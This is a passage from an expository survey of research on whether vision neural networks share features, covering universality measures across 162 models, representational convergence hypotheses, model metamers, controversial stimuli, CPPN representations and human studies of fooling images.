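Correlation can still mislead, as when one matched pair responded to where a dog's tongue would normally be in a picture that showed no tongue. The method also failed on diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since shown matches between diffusion transformers and OpenCLIP models at four sizes, however. The 50 concepts are also few compared with the thousands of units in each model.

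A sparse autoencoder can separate the features that mixed units combine. It is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as the sum of a few directions from a long list, so a feature spread over many units can still have a single entry in the list. In 2025, Thasarathan and colleagues trained one such network, which they called a universal sparse autoencoder, on a small set of models at once and obtained a list of directions common to all of them. Mahner and colleagues point out that methods like this require aligning the models' activations and matching thousands of features, which is difficult with many models.

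### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

Mahner and colleagues avoided the problem by ignoring individual units and describing each model by which photographs it treats as similar. Mixing the units, as in the example of yellow and bands, does not change these similarities, so two such networks would get identical descriptions.

The 162 models include 99 convolutional networks, which pass small filters over a picture, and 51 transformers. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the pair from the 2014 transfer test, are among them. The 22,248 photographs show 1,854 kinds of object, with 12 examples of each.

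For each model, the procedure has three steps:

1. Record the activations zᵢ that each photograph i produces in the layer just before the output.
2. Calculate the similarity of every two photographs as exp(−|zᵢ − zⱼ|² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for very different ones. This gives a table S with 22,248 rows and columns.
3. Find a table W with 22,248 rows, 50 columns and no negative numbers, such that W multiplied by its own transpose comes as close as possible to S.

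Each column of W is a dimension that gives every photograph a score of zero or more. Two photographs count as similar if they score highly on the same dimensions. Because no score is negative, dimensions can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret. Since every dimension is a list of scores for the same photographs, the researchers could compare dimensions from any two models directly.

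#### Scoring how often a dimension recurs

The similarity between a dimension w in one model and a dimension v in another is the square of the cosine of the angle between them:

s(w, v) = (w·v)² / (|w|² × |v|²)

It is 1 if the two lists of scores are proportional and 0 if no photograph scores above zero on both. The following invented example has two models, four photographs and two dimensions per model.

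| Dimension | School bus | Taxi | Beagle | Tabby cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A1 and B1 both pick out vehicles, and B2 picks out animals. A2 might be something like stripes. The similarities are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 1 | 0 |
| **A2** | 2² / (5 × 2) = 0.4 | 1² / (5 × 2) = 0.1 |

Both of model A's dimensions are closest to B1, but each dimension can be paired only once, so the program compares complete sets of pairs. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.1, while the opposite arrangement gives 0.4. The program chooses the higher total, even though the pair A2 and B2 contributes only 0.1 to it.

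Two lists without negative numbers usually overlap a little by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. They shuffled the photographs in the other model 1,000 times, repeated the matching each time and took the value a that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. For an original score s, the corrected score is (s − a) / (1 − a), or zero if that is negative. If a were 0.08 for both dimensions, A1 would keep its score of 1 and A2 would fall to about 0.02.

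A dimension's universality score is the average of its corrected scores over all the other models. For dimension k of model m, with 162 models,

universality(m, k) = (1/161) × the sum over every other model m′ of corrected s(w of m and k, its partner in m′)

If A2's partner in a third model had a corrected score of 0.30, its universality across the two other models would be 0.16.

#### What recurs and what does not

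The 162 models have 8,100 dimensions in total, with universality scores from 0.0003 to 0.54. No dimension could realistically reach 1, because the same model gives slightly different dimensions when the search for W starts from different random numbers. Repeated runs on one model had a median similarity of 0.84, a practical ceiling, and the highest universality score is about 64% of that.

A typical dimension is much less widely shared, with an average score of 0.196, compared with 0.030 for random noise. Mahner and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights, which scored only 0.047 when compared with the trained models but 0.223 when compared with one another. A network's design and the photographs can therefore produce a fair amount of agreement without learning. Training seems to replace these shared dimensions with different ones.

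To find out what the dimensions contain, the researchers chose 1,059 representative ones and showed online participants the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each, with at most one per kind of object. Participants judged whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. They saw a shared concept, with or without a shared appearance, in 80% of the most universal dimensions, which leaves about 16% with only a shared appearance.

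Evidence beyond the participants' judgment also supports this result. The better the objects' names predicted a dimension's scores, the more universal the dimension tended to be, with a correlation of 0.62. For simple image statistics such as brightness, colour and edges, the correlation was zero.

The last layer before the output has to support the model's task, often sorting objects into categories, so analysing that layer could have favoured concepts. Mahner and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis at three earlier depths. At the earliest depth, participants saw a common concept in only 17% of the dimensions. Even there, more universal dimensions tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.55 just before the output.

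#### Design, training and the brain

No single design choice explains which models have more universal dimensions. Universality had almost no relationship with a model's size or ImageNet accuracy. It did not differ significantly between architectures, or between models trained on the standard ImageNet and those trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes.

Some of these comparisons were too small to rule out a real effect. For example, ten networks trained without labels differed considerably by training method, but the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The training task clearly mattered in another group, where networks of the same design learned 23 different tasks from the same photographs. The network trained to classify objects had the most universal dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise had the least universal. In a separate comparison,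 a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the score of one trained on ImageNet. Training is therefore relevant, even though no single factor explains the results.

The more universal dimensions also predict some human and animal responses better than the less universal ones do. In one test, people looked at three objects and chose the odd one out. Researchers using only the more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted the choice correctly 42% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

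The researchers also predicted the activity of cells in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects. The more universal half again did better. Across whole models, average universality had a correlation of 0.74 with success at predicting this activity.

A further experiment suggests that the link with human judgments is more than a coincidence. Of nine models that others had trained further to match human similarity judgments, eight had become more universal. Average universality rose from 0.203 to 0.258. Nobody had trained these models to resemble one another, although a shared training target could be expected to make them more alike.

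### Does this rule out shared alien features?

Mahner and colleagues found that more universal dimensions were easier for people to interpret at every depth they examined, which is evidence against the idea that the features networks share are mainly alien. The many dimensions that people could not interpret mostly belonged to one model or a few, but they contributed about as much to a model's similarity table as the universal ones did.

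The weakness is that participants saw which photographs scored highly on a dimension, but not what in them produced the score. If a network recognises school buses by yellow and dark bands alone, its highest-scoring photographs will still show school buses, and people will say the photographs share a concept. The same would happen if the network used a faint pattern that no person can see, as long as the pattern nearly always accompanies buses.

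The universality score has the same limitation. Two networks could give high scores to the same photographs of buses for different reasons, and their dimensions would still match. The study is therefore good evidence that networks don't share groupings of objects that make no sense to people, but much weaker evidence that they don't share cues that make no sense to people. In ordinary photographs, the cue and the object nearly always appear together. Evolved images can separate the two, but the study did not include any.

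Its models also come from a narrow range. Nearly all were trained on photographs people had taken, and most were built for tasks people find useful, such as naming objects or matching pictures to captions. It is therefore unsurprising that they have some recognisable features in common. Models trained for purposes unrelated to human life might share different features.

The method could also have missed some shared features. With 50 dimensions for 1,854 kinds of object, each dimension has to cover about 37 kinds on average, so a feature that matters only for school buses is unlikely to get its own dimension. Mahner and colleagues add that their method cannot separate features in superposition, where a network stores several features in overlapping combinations of units. Some of the dimensions that looked private and meaningless may be mixtures that another method would separate into features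 that are shared, readable or both.

### How far models converge

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed a much bolder version of the idea that networks share features. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if one model learned from pictures and the other from text. As evidence, they compared how vision models arrange images with how language models arrange the captions, and found that the two arrangements were more alike for better language models.

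*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two features of the measurements can create this trend without any real convergence. One is width, the number of values a model uses to describe each item. Many similarity measures give unrelated representations a score above zero, and for a popular one, centered kernel alignment (CKA), this score grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of items. Better models are usually wider, so their scores rise even if their representations are not converging. With 1,024 image-caption pairs, the widest models used eight times as many values per item as there were pairs.

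Depth can also inflate similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both with a method much like the chance correction in the 162-model study. They shuffled the captions among the images, recalculated the best score over all pairs of layers, and counted only similarity above the level that 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The table shows the correlation between each measure of similarity and the language model's capability.

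| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | The whole arrangement of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The whole arrangement of items | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten items are closest to each item | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The nearest-neighbour measure barely changed because chance has little effect on it. Two unrelated models of any width would share about 10 in 1,023 neighbours, or 1%.

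Models may therefore all place a school bus near taxis and fire engines but differ in how far they place all three from dogs. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. They found agreement only on which items are neighbours, not on the exact distances between them.

Others have questioned how much either result means. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the two hypotheses rely on criteria of different strength. They say the Platonic claim requires the strongest kind of agreement, but its evidence is shared neighbours, one of the weakest kinds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that without a criterion for what a representation is about, researchers may mistake spurious correlations for a shared picture of reality. The 162-model study faces a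 similar problem, since a dimension that picks out photographs of buses may not represent buses.

That study came fairly close to measuring shared neighbours. For most models, σ in the similarity formula was between 0.4 and 0.5 times the median distance between photographs. With σ at 0.45 times the median, two photographs at the median distance have a similarity of exp(−1 / (2 × 0.45²)), or about 0.08. The similarity table therefore mainly reflects which photographs are close together, which is the kind of agreement that remained after the correction.

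However, larger and more accurate vision models did not have more universal dimensions, so the study does not support the Platonic hypothesis on scale. This does not directly contradict the other experiments, because the study compared vision models with one another, while the trend in those experiments was between vision and language.

Even if the Platonic hypothesis were fully correct, it would be a poor argument that models share concepts alien to people. If capable models converge because they all capture the structure of the world shown in photographs, the features they share should be among those people are most likely to recognise, because people learned to see from the same world.

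### Whether robust training makes networks more alike

Adversarial training, which discourages networks from relying on features that small hostile changes to an image can disrupt, might also lead networks to learn similar features. In 2022, Jones and colleagues argued that networks trained this way for the same task learn similar representations, whatever their architecture or starting weights.

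*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this claim with four similarity measures on three image datasets. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the relationship was significant for only one measure, which compares nearest neighbours.

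More robust networks agreed with each other less often on how to label ordinary photographs. This may be partly because robust training usually lowers accuracy, and networks tend to disagree most about photographs they get wrong.

The result was different for pictures made to contain only what one network uses, which other researchers call metamers. The researchers made them by adjusting an unrelated photograph to match a target image's activations, as Ilyas and colleagues had done for their single-network training sets. For an ordinary network, the result still looked like the starting photograph. For a robust network, it contained recognisable parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish but not the dark background. The researchers then showed these pictures to a second network that was as robust as the first. The more robust the two networks were, the more often they agreed.

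This fits the finding by Springer and colleagues that adversarial examples made with a mildly robust network transfer better to other architectures. In both cases, robust training led to features that other networks were more likely to use, and people could see some of those features in the metamers.

The researchers traced the disagreement on ordinary photographs to the final layer, which turns features into labels. When they retrained only that layer, the robust networks' outputs became more alike. Networks can evidently have similar features but weigh them differently. So although GoogLeNet rejected about four in five of the images evolved for AlexNet, it may still have the features that AlexNet responded to in them.

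## Features that belong to one network only

Researchers looking for shared features usually show ordinary photographs to several networks and measure what the responses have in common. Networks are most likely to respond similarly to these photographs because they were trained on similar ones. Finding features that only one network has requires images made for that purpose.

### Pictures that match a photograph inside one network

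A screen produces yellow by mixing red and green light. The mixture is physically different from pure yellow light, but it has the same effect on the receptors in the eye, so people see the same colour. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for neural networks. For each photograph, they did the following:

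1. Show the photograph to the network and record A, the list of activations in one chosen layer.
2. Show the network an image of random noise and record its activations A′ in the same layer.
3. Calculate the error |A − A′| / |A|, where the bars stand for the length of a list treated as a vector.
4. Shift every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the error, without changing the network's weights, and repeat for 24,000 steps.

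Each layer calculates its values from earlier ones, so a picture that matches the photograph in the chosen layer also matches it in all later layers and gets the same label. The values in earlier layers can still differ.

For example, the toy bus classifier from the discussion of transfer adds a picture's yellowness to the strength of its black bands, so a typical bus at (1, 1) scores 2. A picture at (−1, 3), with less yellow than average and very strong bands, also scores 2, and both get a confidence of 0.88. The classifier's confidence doesn't change when a picture loses some yellowness and gains the same amount of band strength. The second toy classifier, which doubles the yellowness and ignores the bands, also gives the typical bus 0.88, but it gives the picture at (−1, 3) only 0.12.

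The search for a fooling image raises the network's score for a label as high as possible, which reveals what the network responds to. Metamers instead reveal what the network ignores, because they produce the same activations as a photograph but can otherwise differ from it.

Any system that recognises objects has to ignore many things, such as the lighting and the angle of view. Feather and colleagues tested whether networks ignore the same things as people. If they do, a person should still see a bear in the metamer of a bear. The researchers asked people to name the metamers rather than tell them apart from the photographs, because people can notice many differences that do not matter for naming an object.

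#### How well people recognised them

The test used 400 photographs, 25 for each of 16 categories such as bear, clock and truck. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as its photograph and the two produced much more similar activations than randomly paired pictures did.

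They tested five ImageNet networks of different designs and then five more trained on larger datasets, with similar results for all ten. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition declined in later layers and was close to chance in the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Participants' answers for these late metamers had no consistent pattern, so people apparently were not seeing some other object instead.

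Feather and colleagues then changed the networks, and in one case the search, to see what would make the metamers easier to recognise.

| Change | Effect on people's recognition of the metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Still low, and near chance for the final layers |
| Training on restyled photographs, to reduce reliance on texture | No improvement |
| Training on photographs with random alterations | No improvement comparable to adversarial training |
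| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but late metamers remained harder to recognise than photographs |
| Favouring smooth pictures during the search | A smaller improvement than adversarial training |
| Filtering out fine detail before the network shrinks its internal maps | Large improvement in middle layers, little in the final ones |

A reliance on texture may help explain why networks accept fooling images such as an endless grid of buttons. But reducing that reliance with restyled photographs did not bring what the networks ignore any closer to what people ignore.

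Adversarial training made networks' metamers easier for people to recognise, but apparently not just because it makes networks harder to mislead. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one much more easily.

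#### How well other networks recognised them

To test whether other networks can recognise metamers that people cannot, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the others. The others generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, and did little better with those from networks trained without labels. They recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a standard network discards is specific to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of these idiosyncrasies.

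Across 219 combinations of network and layer, the metamers that people recognised were mostly the ones that other networks recognised, and the correlation was strong. This is evidence against widely shared alien features, which should produce metamers that other networks recognise and people do not.

Part of the correlation, however, probably comes from layer depth, since both humans and networks find early-layer metamers easy to recognise and late-layer ones hard. The correlation is also between averages, which could hide a few pictures that only networks recognise. And the search does not sample all possible metamers evenly, so it may favour some kinds.

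People might also have blind spots of their own. Feather and colleagues could not test this, because making a metamer requires access to a system's internal responses. They think such blind spots are avoidable in principle, since fairly simple changes reduced them in networks. To address the lack of access, *MAME* uses feedback from people to guide the search for metamers.

#### Metamers for several networks at once

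If the strangeness of metamers comes from what one network ignores, matching several networks at once should reduce it. In the toy example, a metamer of the typical bus for both classifiers has to satisfy two equations:

x₁ + x₂ = 2

2x₁ = 2

The only solution is (1, 1), the bus itself. Real networks allow far more solutions, but each added network still rules out pictures that depend on another network's blind spots.

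*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that late-layer metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but those matched to a group of convolutional networks could look natural and recognisable. A metamer counted as recognisable if it got the same classification as its photograph, which is weaker evidence than a survey of people. Still, the result suggests that the information these networks jointly preserve about a photograph looks fairly normal.

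*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method beyond pictures and sounds to networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links.

### Pictures that two networks disagree about

Metamers test one network at a time. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead made pictures that two networks label differently, such as a picture that network A labels a 7 and network B labels a 3. Whichever label people give the picture, at least one of the networks must be wrong.

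They gave each network a separate score between 0 and 1 for every label, so that it could detect several digits in a picture or none. The search starts with noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the smallest of four numbers:

- A's score for 7
- 1 minus A's score for 3
- B's score for 3
- 1 minus B's score for 7

Suppose that A gives 0.9 for 7 and 0.1 for 3, while B gives 0.8 for 3 and 0.3 for 7. The four numbers are 0.9, 0.9 (1 − 0.1), 0.8 and 0.7 (1 − 0.3), and the picture's score is the lowest, 0.7. Golan and colleagues required at least 0.75, so they would have rejected the picture because B's 0.3 for 7 is too high.

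#### What people saw in them

In one experiment, 30 people rated 720 of these pictures and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. For every picture, they gave the probability that each of the ten digits was present, and could rate all ten at zero. The 720 pictures came from every possible pairing of nine digit classifiers. In another experiment, 60 people rated pictures from seven classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

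The result depended heavily on the kind of classifier. When both were ordinary discriminative networks, the pictures usually looked meaningless to people. For example, one network detected a 7 and the other a 3 where people saw no digit. This also happened with a network trained on many non-digit pictures as well as digits, which is consistent with the finding that adding a class for fooling images did not protect digit classifiers.

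When one of the two networks was a generative model, which estimates how likely a picture is for each digit, the picture was almost always recognisable as the digit that the generative model had detected. A generative model with a separate network for each digit best predicted people's ratings. For CIFAR-10, the best predictor was a hybrid trained both to classify pictures and to model what they look like.

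These results support Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that a classifier would be harder to fool if it estimated how likely a picture is to occur. Golan and colleagues tested this only on small pictures in ten classes, and even on those, the best models predicted a participant's ratings less well than the average of the other participants' ratings did. On ordinary handwritten digits, the generative models did worse than the discriminative ones.

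#### What a disagreement reveals

Two networks with the same features can still disagree about an image, so disagreement does not prove that one has a feature the other lacks. Suppose a third toy bus classifier measures the same two features as the original and differs only in its weights, which are 1.5 for yellow and 0.5 for bands. Both classifiers give a typical bus a confidence of 0.88. But for a picture at (−5, 11), which has very little yellow and very strong bands, the original's confidence is 0.998 and the third's is 0.12.

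The search also specifically targets disagreements, so finding some is weak evidence of how common they are. What people see in the pictures is more informative.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) applied the method to four adversarially trained networks, using an image generator so that every picture contained object-like forms. The networks gave conflicting labels with high confidence. The 60 participants largely agreed with one another about what they saw, but agreed with each network no more often than chance.

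This result is less damning than it sounds if people were choosing between the two disputed labels. One of the two networks would then match whichever label a person chose, so the average across all four would have to be 50%. The experiment also found that none of the four stood out as closer to people. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, but it evidently does not make a network respond to every unusual picture as a person would.

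Researchers can also choose pictures for which networks differ in their internal activations rather than their labels. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compares 16 layers in each of six networks that process faces. With randomly chosen faces, the early layers of different networks looked alike. With faces chosen to bring out disagreements, each network's layers formed a separate cluster.

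How similar two networks seem depends on the pictures used to compare them. The study of 162 vision models used ordinary photographs of objects but still found many dimensions that belonged to only one model or a few. Pictures chosen to bring out differences between the models would probably have made them seem even less similar.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Metamers and controversial stimuli are unusual inputs that reveal hidden differences. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied CPPNs small enough to inspect every unit directly. CPPNs are networks that draw pictures instead of classifying them.

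Researchers started with the image of a skull that people had bred on Picbreeder. They rearranged the network that generates it into regular layers without changing what the network computes. They then gave a copy of this network new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the colour of every pixel. The trained copy's skull looks identical to the original.

Each unit in a CPPN has an activation at every pixel, so its activations can be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists. Different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final output.

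Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time, keeping the others fixed. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth and changing another makes an eye wink, while the rest of the picture still looks like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that make no sense for a face and usually breaks its symmetry. The researchers chose the published examples to show each network at its best, but they also released the full set.

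#### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network stores what should be one rule in several disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means things that should vary independently affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the leaves in the background.

A simple example of fracture is the V-shaped function y = |x|, which Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use to explain the idea. Here are two ways to write it, where max(0, x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise:

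unified: y = k × [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

fractured: y = a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x)

When k, a and b equal 1, both formulas produce the same V. Raising k to 1.2 makes both arms steeper and keeps the V symmetric, while raising a to 1.2 makes only the right arm steeper. The fractured formula produces a symmetric V only when a and b are equal, because they set the slopes of the two arms separately.

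Kumar and colleagues also examined combinations of units, because the trained network might be just as orderly when viewed through the right ones, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull still lost its structure.

The difference also affects how the networks respond to retraining. Lehman and Stanley retrained both kinds of network on only part of the picture, first to open the skull's mouth and then to close it, and repeated this 30 times. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the trained one gradually corrupted it. When they instead retrained the networks to add an arbitrary X to one side of the skull, both deteriorated badly. The evolved network's advantage was therefore limited to changes that suited its way of organising the face.

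#### Whether gradient descent is to blame

The networks being compared differ in more than their training method. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. Woolley and Stanley's evolutionary searches for fixed targets also produced messy networks, so having a fixed target may matter more than whether the search uses evolution or gradient descent.

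The wiring also matters. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of a network's weights that could change slightly without making its picture unrecognisable to a vision-language model. After three standard methods of removing weights, the share was zero. Removing units that duplicated others in the same layer instead left the share above zero, although the networks had the same number of weights. The share also peaked at a number of layers that differed from picture to picture.

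In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent but added a reward for activations that are easy to reconstruct. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and the first network's training score improves when this is easy to do. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed more regular units that followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. A network trained without the extra reward drew almost the same butterfly, but its internal structure was much less orderly. Gradient descent can therefore produce orderly networks, but it does not reliably do so when only accuracy is rewarded.

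#### How far this applies to classifiers

A CPPN learns only a single picture, which is a very different task from a classifier's. If it gives each half of a face the right colours, it is not rewarded for treating the halves as related. A classifier has to recognise school buses from both sides and in many positions, so treating each case separately would work less well. Kumar and colleagues accept that many examples might turn fractured pieces into one rule, but they leave the question open.

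The design of many classifiers also prevents one kind of fracture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, so it does not need separate stripe detectors for the left and right sides. It could still be fractured in other ways, for instance by using unrelated features for the front and side views of a bus.

For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. In March 2025, for example, an OpenAI image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed to do the same for an ape. Separate procedures for drawing human and ape hands would explain this, but so would a lack of suitable pictures of apes. Do and colleagues left out convolutional networks and transformers because nobody yet knows what an orderly solution would look like in them.

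The skull is therefore weak evidence that image classifiers are fractured. It is much better evidence that networks with the same behaviour can be organised differently inside, because the two networks match at every pixel they were made to draw.

### What a shared label leaves open

If two classifiers gave the same labels to 1,000 evolved pictures, they would have matched on only a tiny fraction of the pictures they could receive. The skull networks match far more completely and still work differently, so matching labels cannot establish that classifiers share internal features.

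Metamers and controversial stimuli show how easily networks disagree on pictures unlike their training data. Evolved patterns are also unlike that data, yet retrained copies of an ImageNet network agreed on almost two thirds of them. This is stronger evidence for shared features than a similar rate of agreement on photographs would be.

Evolved patterns often transfer to other networks, whereas late-layer metamers rarely do. One likely reason is that a metamer starts as noise and changes only as far as one network requires, so it can keep a lot that doesn't affect that network but does affect another. An evolved CPPN pattern has large, regular shapes and little clutter, so it contains less that could disrupt another network's response. It still contains something specific to the network it evolved for, since that network usually gives it the higher score.

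Metamers could help separate the features of an evolved picture that only one network uses from those that several networks share. Researchers could take the picture that AlexNet labels a starfish and, starting from noise, generate a new picture that produces the same activations in several networks that all accept the label. The new picture would have to keep whatever all the networks rely on, but could differ in anything they ignore. If people could see a starfish in it, or at least a starfish's colours and texture, the shared feature would be familiar. Otherwise, the new picture would be a much better candidate for an alien concept than the original.

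## Whether people see what the networks see

Whether people see a school bus in an evolved image of yellow and black bars depends partly on how a researcher asks. The researcher could ask them to name the image without help, to choose a label from a list, or to say whether it looks like a school bus. Without help, many people would probably say "stripes" or "a wasp". Given a choice between "school bus" and "strawberry", nearly everyone would pick the bus, but the choice would be much harder if the list included "taxi" and "wasp".

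The same picture can seem foreign on one task and familiar on another. To name it correctly without help, people need the picture alone to bring the object to mind. Choosing correctly from a list only requires the right label to fit better than the others. Seeing a resemblance after hearing the label is easiest, because suggestion can make people see a likeness in almost anything. That task needs a control, such as showing several pictures of which only one goes with the label.

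A classifier only ever chooses from a list, so AlexNet cannot answer "stripes".

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict a classifier's answers. They told participants about a machine that identifies pictures but sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess what it had said. Four of their eight experiments used 48 of the CPPN images that fool AlexNet:

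- Participants chose between AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from the other 47 images.
- Participants chose between AlexNet's first and second choices. For a golden blob that AlexNet labelled a bagel, the alternative was "pretzel".
- Participants chose from all 48 labels at once.
- Participants again chose from all 48 labels, but the instructions left out the machine and simply asked what the picture was.

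The last version sounds like unprompted naming, but the list was still on the screen.

A fifth experiment used eight of the evolved images that look like static. Participants saw all eight together, along with a label such as "robin" and five real photographs of robins, and picked the evolved image that matched best. This is a controlled version of telling people the label. The other three experiments used altered digits, altered photographs and 3D models.

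Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people online for each of these five experiments and kept between 161 and 185 after excluding those who quit early or clicked through too fast. When participants chose between AlexNet's label and a random one, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time and preferred it for 45 of the 48 images. When they chose from 48 labels, AlexNet's was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% by chance. People matched each of the eight static images to its label more often than chance.

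Participants also got better at the static task as it went on, which Zhou and Firestone take as a sign that people could learn to read such images. Some of the improvement may come from elimination, since the same eight images stayed on the screen throughout and recognising a few early would have made the rest easier.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could name most of the images without some idea of the options, and they do not claim that participants truly recognised them. They argue that people distinguish between looking like something and being it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier has only one kind of answer for things that look like dogs and things that are dogs. Buckner interprets the experiments similarly, suggesting that networks may capture how similar things look to people but lack the means to separate appearance from reality.

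### How much agreement there was

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and found much less agreement than the original paper suggests. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of participants who matched the network more often than chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the network.

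Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with AlexNet by this measure. By chance, about 26% would get at least two matches and another 37% would get exactly one, and the method counts half of those with one match.

They recommend reporting the average share of images on which a participant matched the network. The table shows both measures.

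| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| AlexNet's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, say what the picture is | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

With 48 labels to choose from, participants matched AlexNet on about five images, compared with the one match expected from guessing. None of the 335 people in those two experiments matched it on as many as half of the images.

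Agreement also varied widely between images. One picture labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and many participants chose that label. A picture labelled "computer keyboard" has rows of rectangles, which fit a keyboard and several other things. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance. On average, AlexNet's label ranked ninth or tenth among the labels people chose.

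A simple model shows how 74% and 10% can come from the same ability. Suppose that for 54% of the images, people can narrow the 48 labels down to six that fit, including AlexNet's, and then guess among them. For the other images, they guess blindly. With 48 labels, they would match AlexNet on

0.54 × 1/6 + 0.46 × 1/48 ≈ 10%

of the images. With two labels, the random alternative would be one of the other five that fit only 5 times in 47, so they would be right about 95% of the time on the images they can narrow down and 50% on the rest. That gives 74% overall.

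Real participants surely varied more than the model does, but it fits both results without assuming that anyone recognised an object. If people could narrow down 1,000 labels at the same rate, about 125 would remain for each image, whereas AlexNet assigns near-certain confidence to one.

### Changing the alternatives and the pictures

If participants were narrowing down the options, they should do worse when all the options fit the picture. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the 48 images and 200 new participants, who chose between AlexNet's label and three alternatives. The alternatives were random for half of the participants, while the other half saw ones that the researchers thought shared visible features with the picture. For a bright orange curve that AlexNet labelled a volcano, the second group's alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

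People agreed with AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% of the time when they were similar, compared with 25% expected from guessing. AlexNet's confidence in its label was above 99% for each picture, and its 1,000 possible labels included all of these alternatives.

Both sets of alternative labels influence the result. Random labels make the task easy, while the researchers chose the similar ones because they seemed to fit what a person sees. The experiment shows that people notice something relevant, such as an orange curve, but can't tell from it which of several objects the picture is supposed to show. AlexNet may choose "volcano" because of another cue that people miss, or it may use the same orange curve and have learned from its training photographs that such curves usually belong to volcanoes.

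The choice of picture matters as much as the choice of labels. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had evolved five images for each of these labels. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the labelled object, then asked new participants to choose between that label and random alternatives for each of the selected images. The new participants agreed with AlexNet well above chance on the best images and below chance on the worst, even though AlexNet was equally confident in both.

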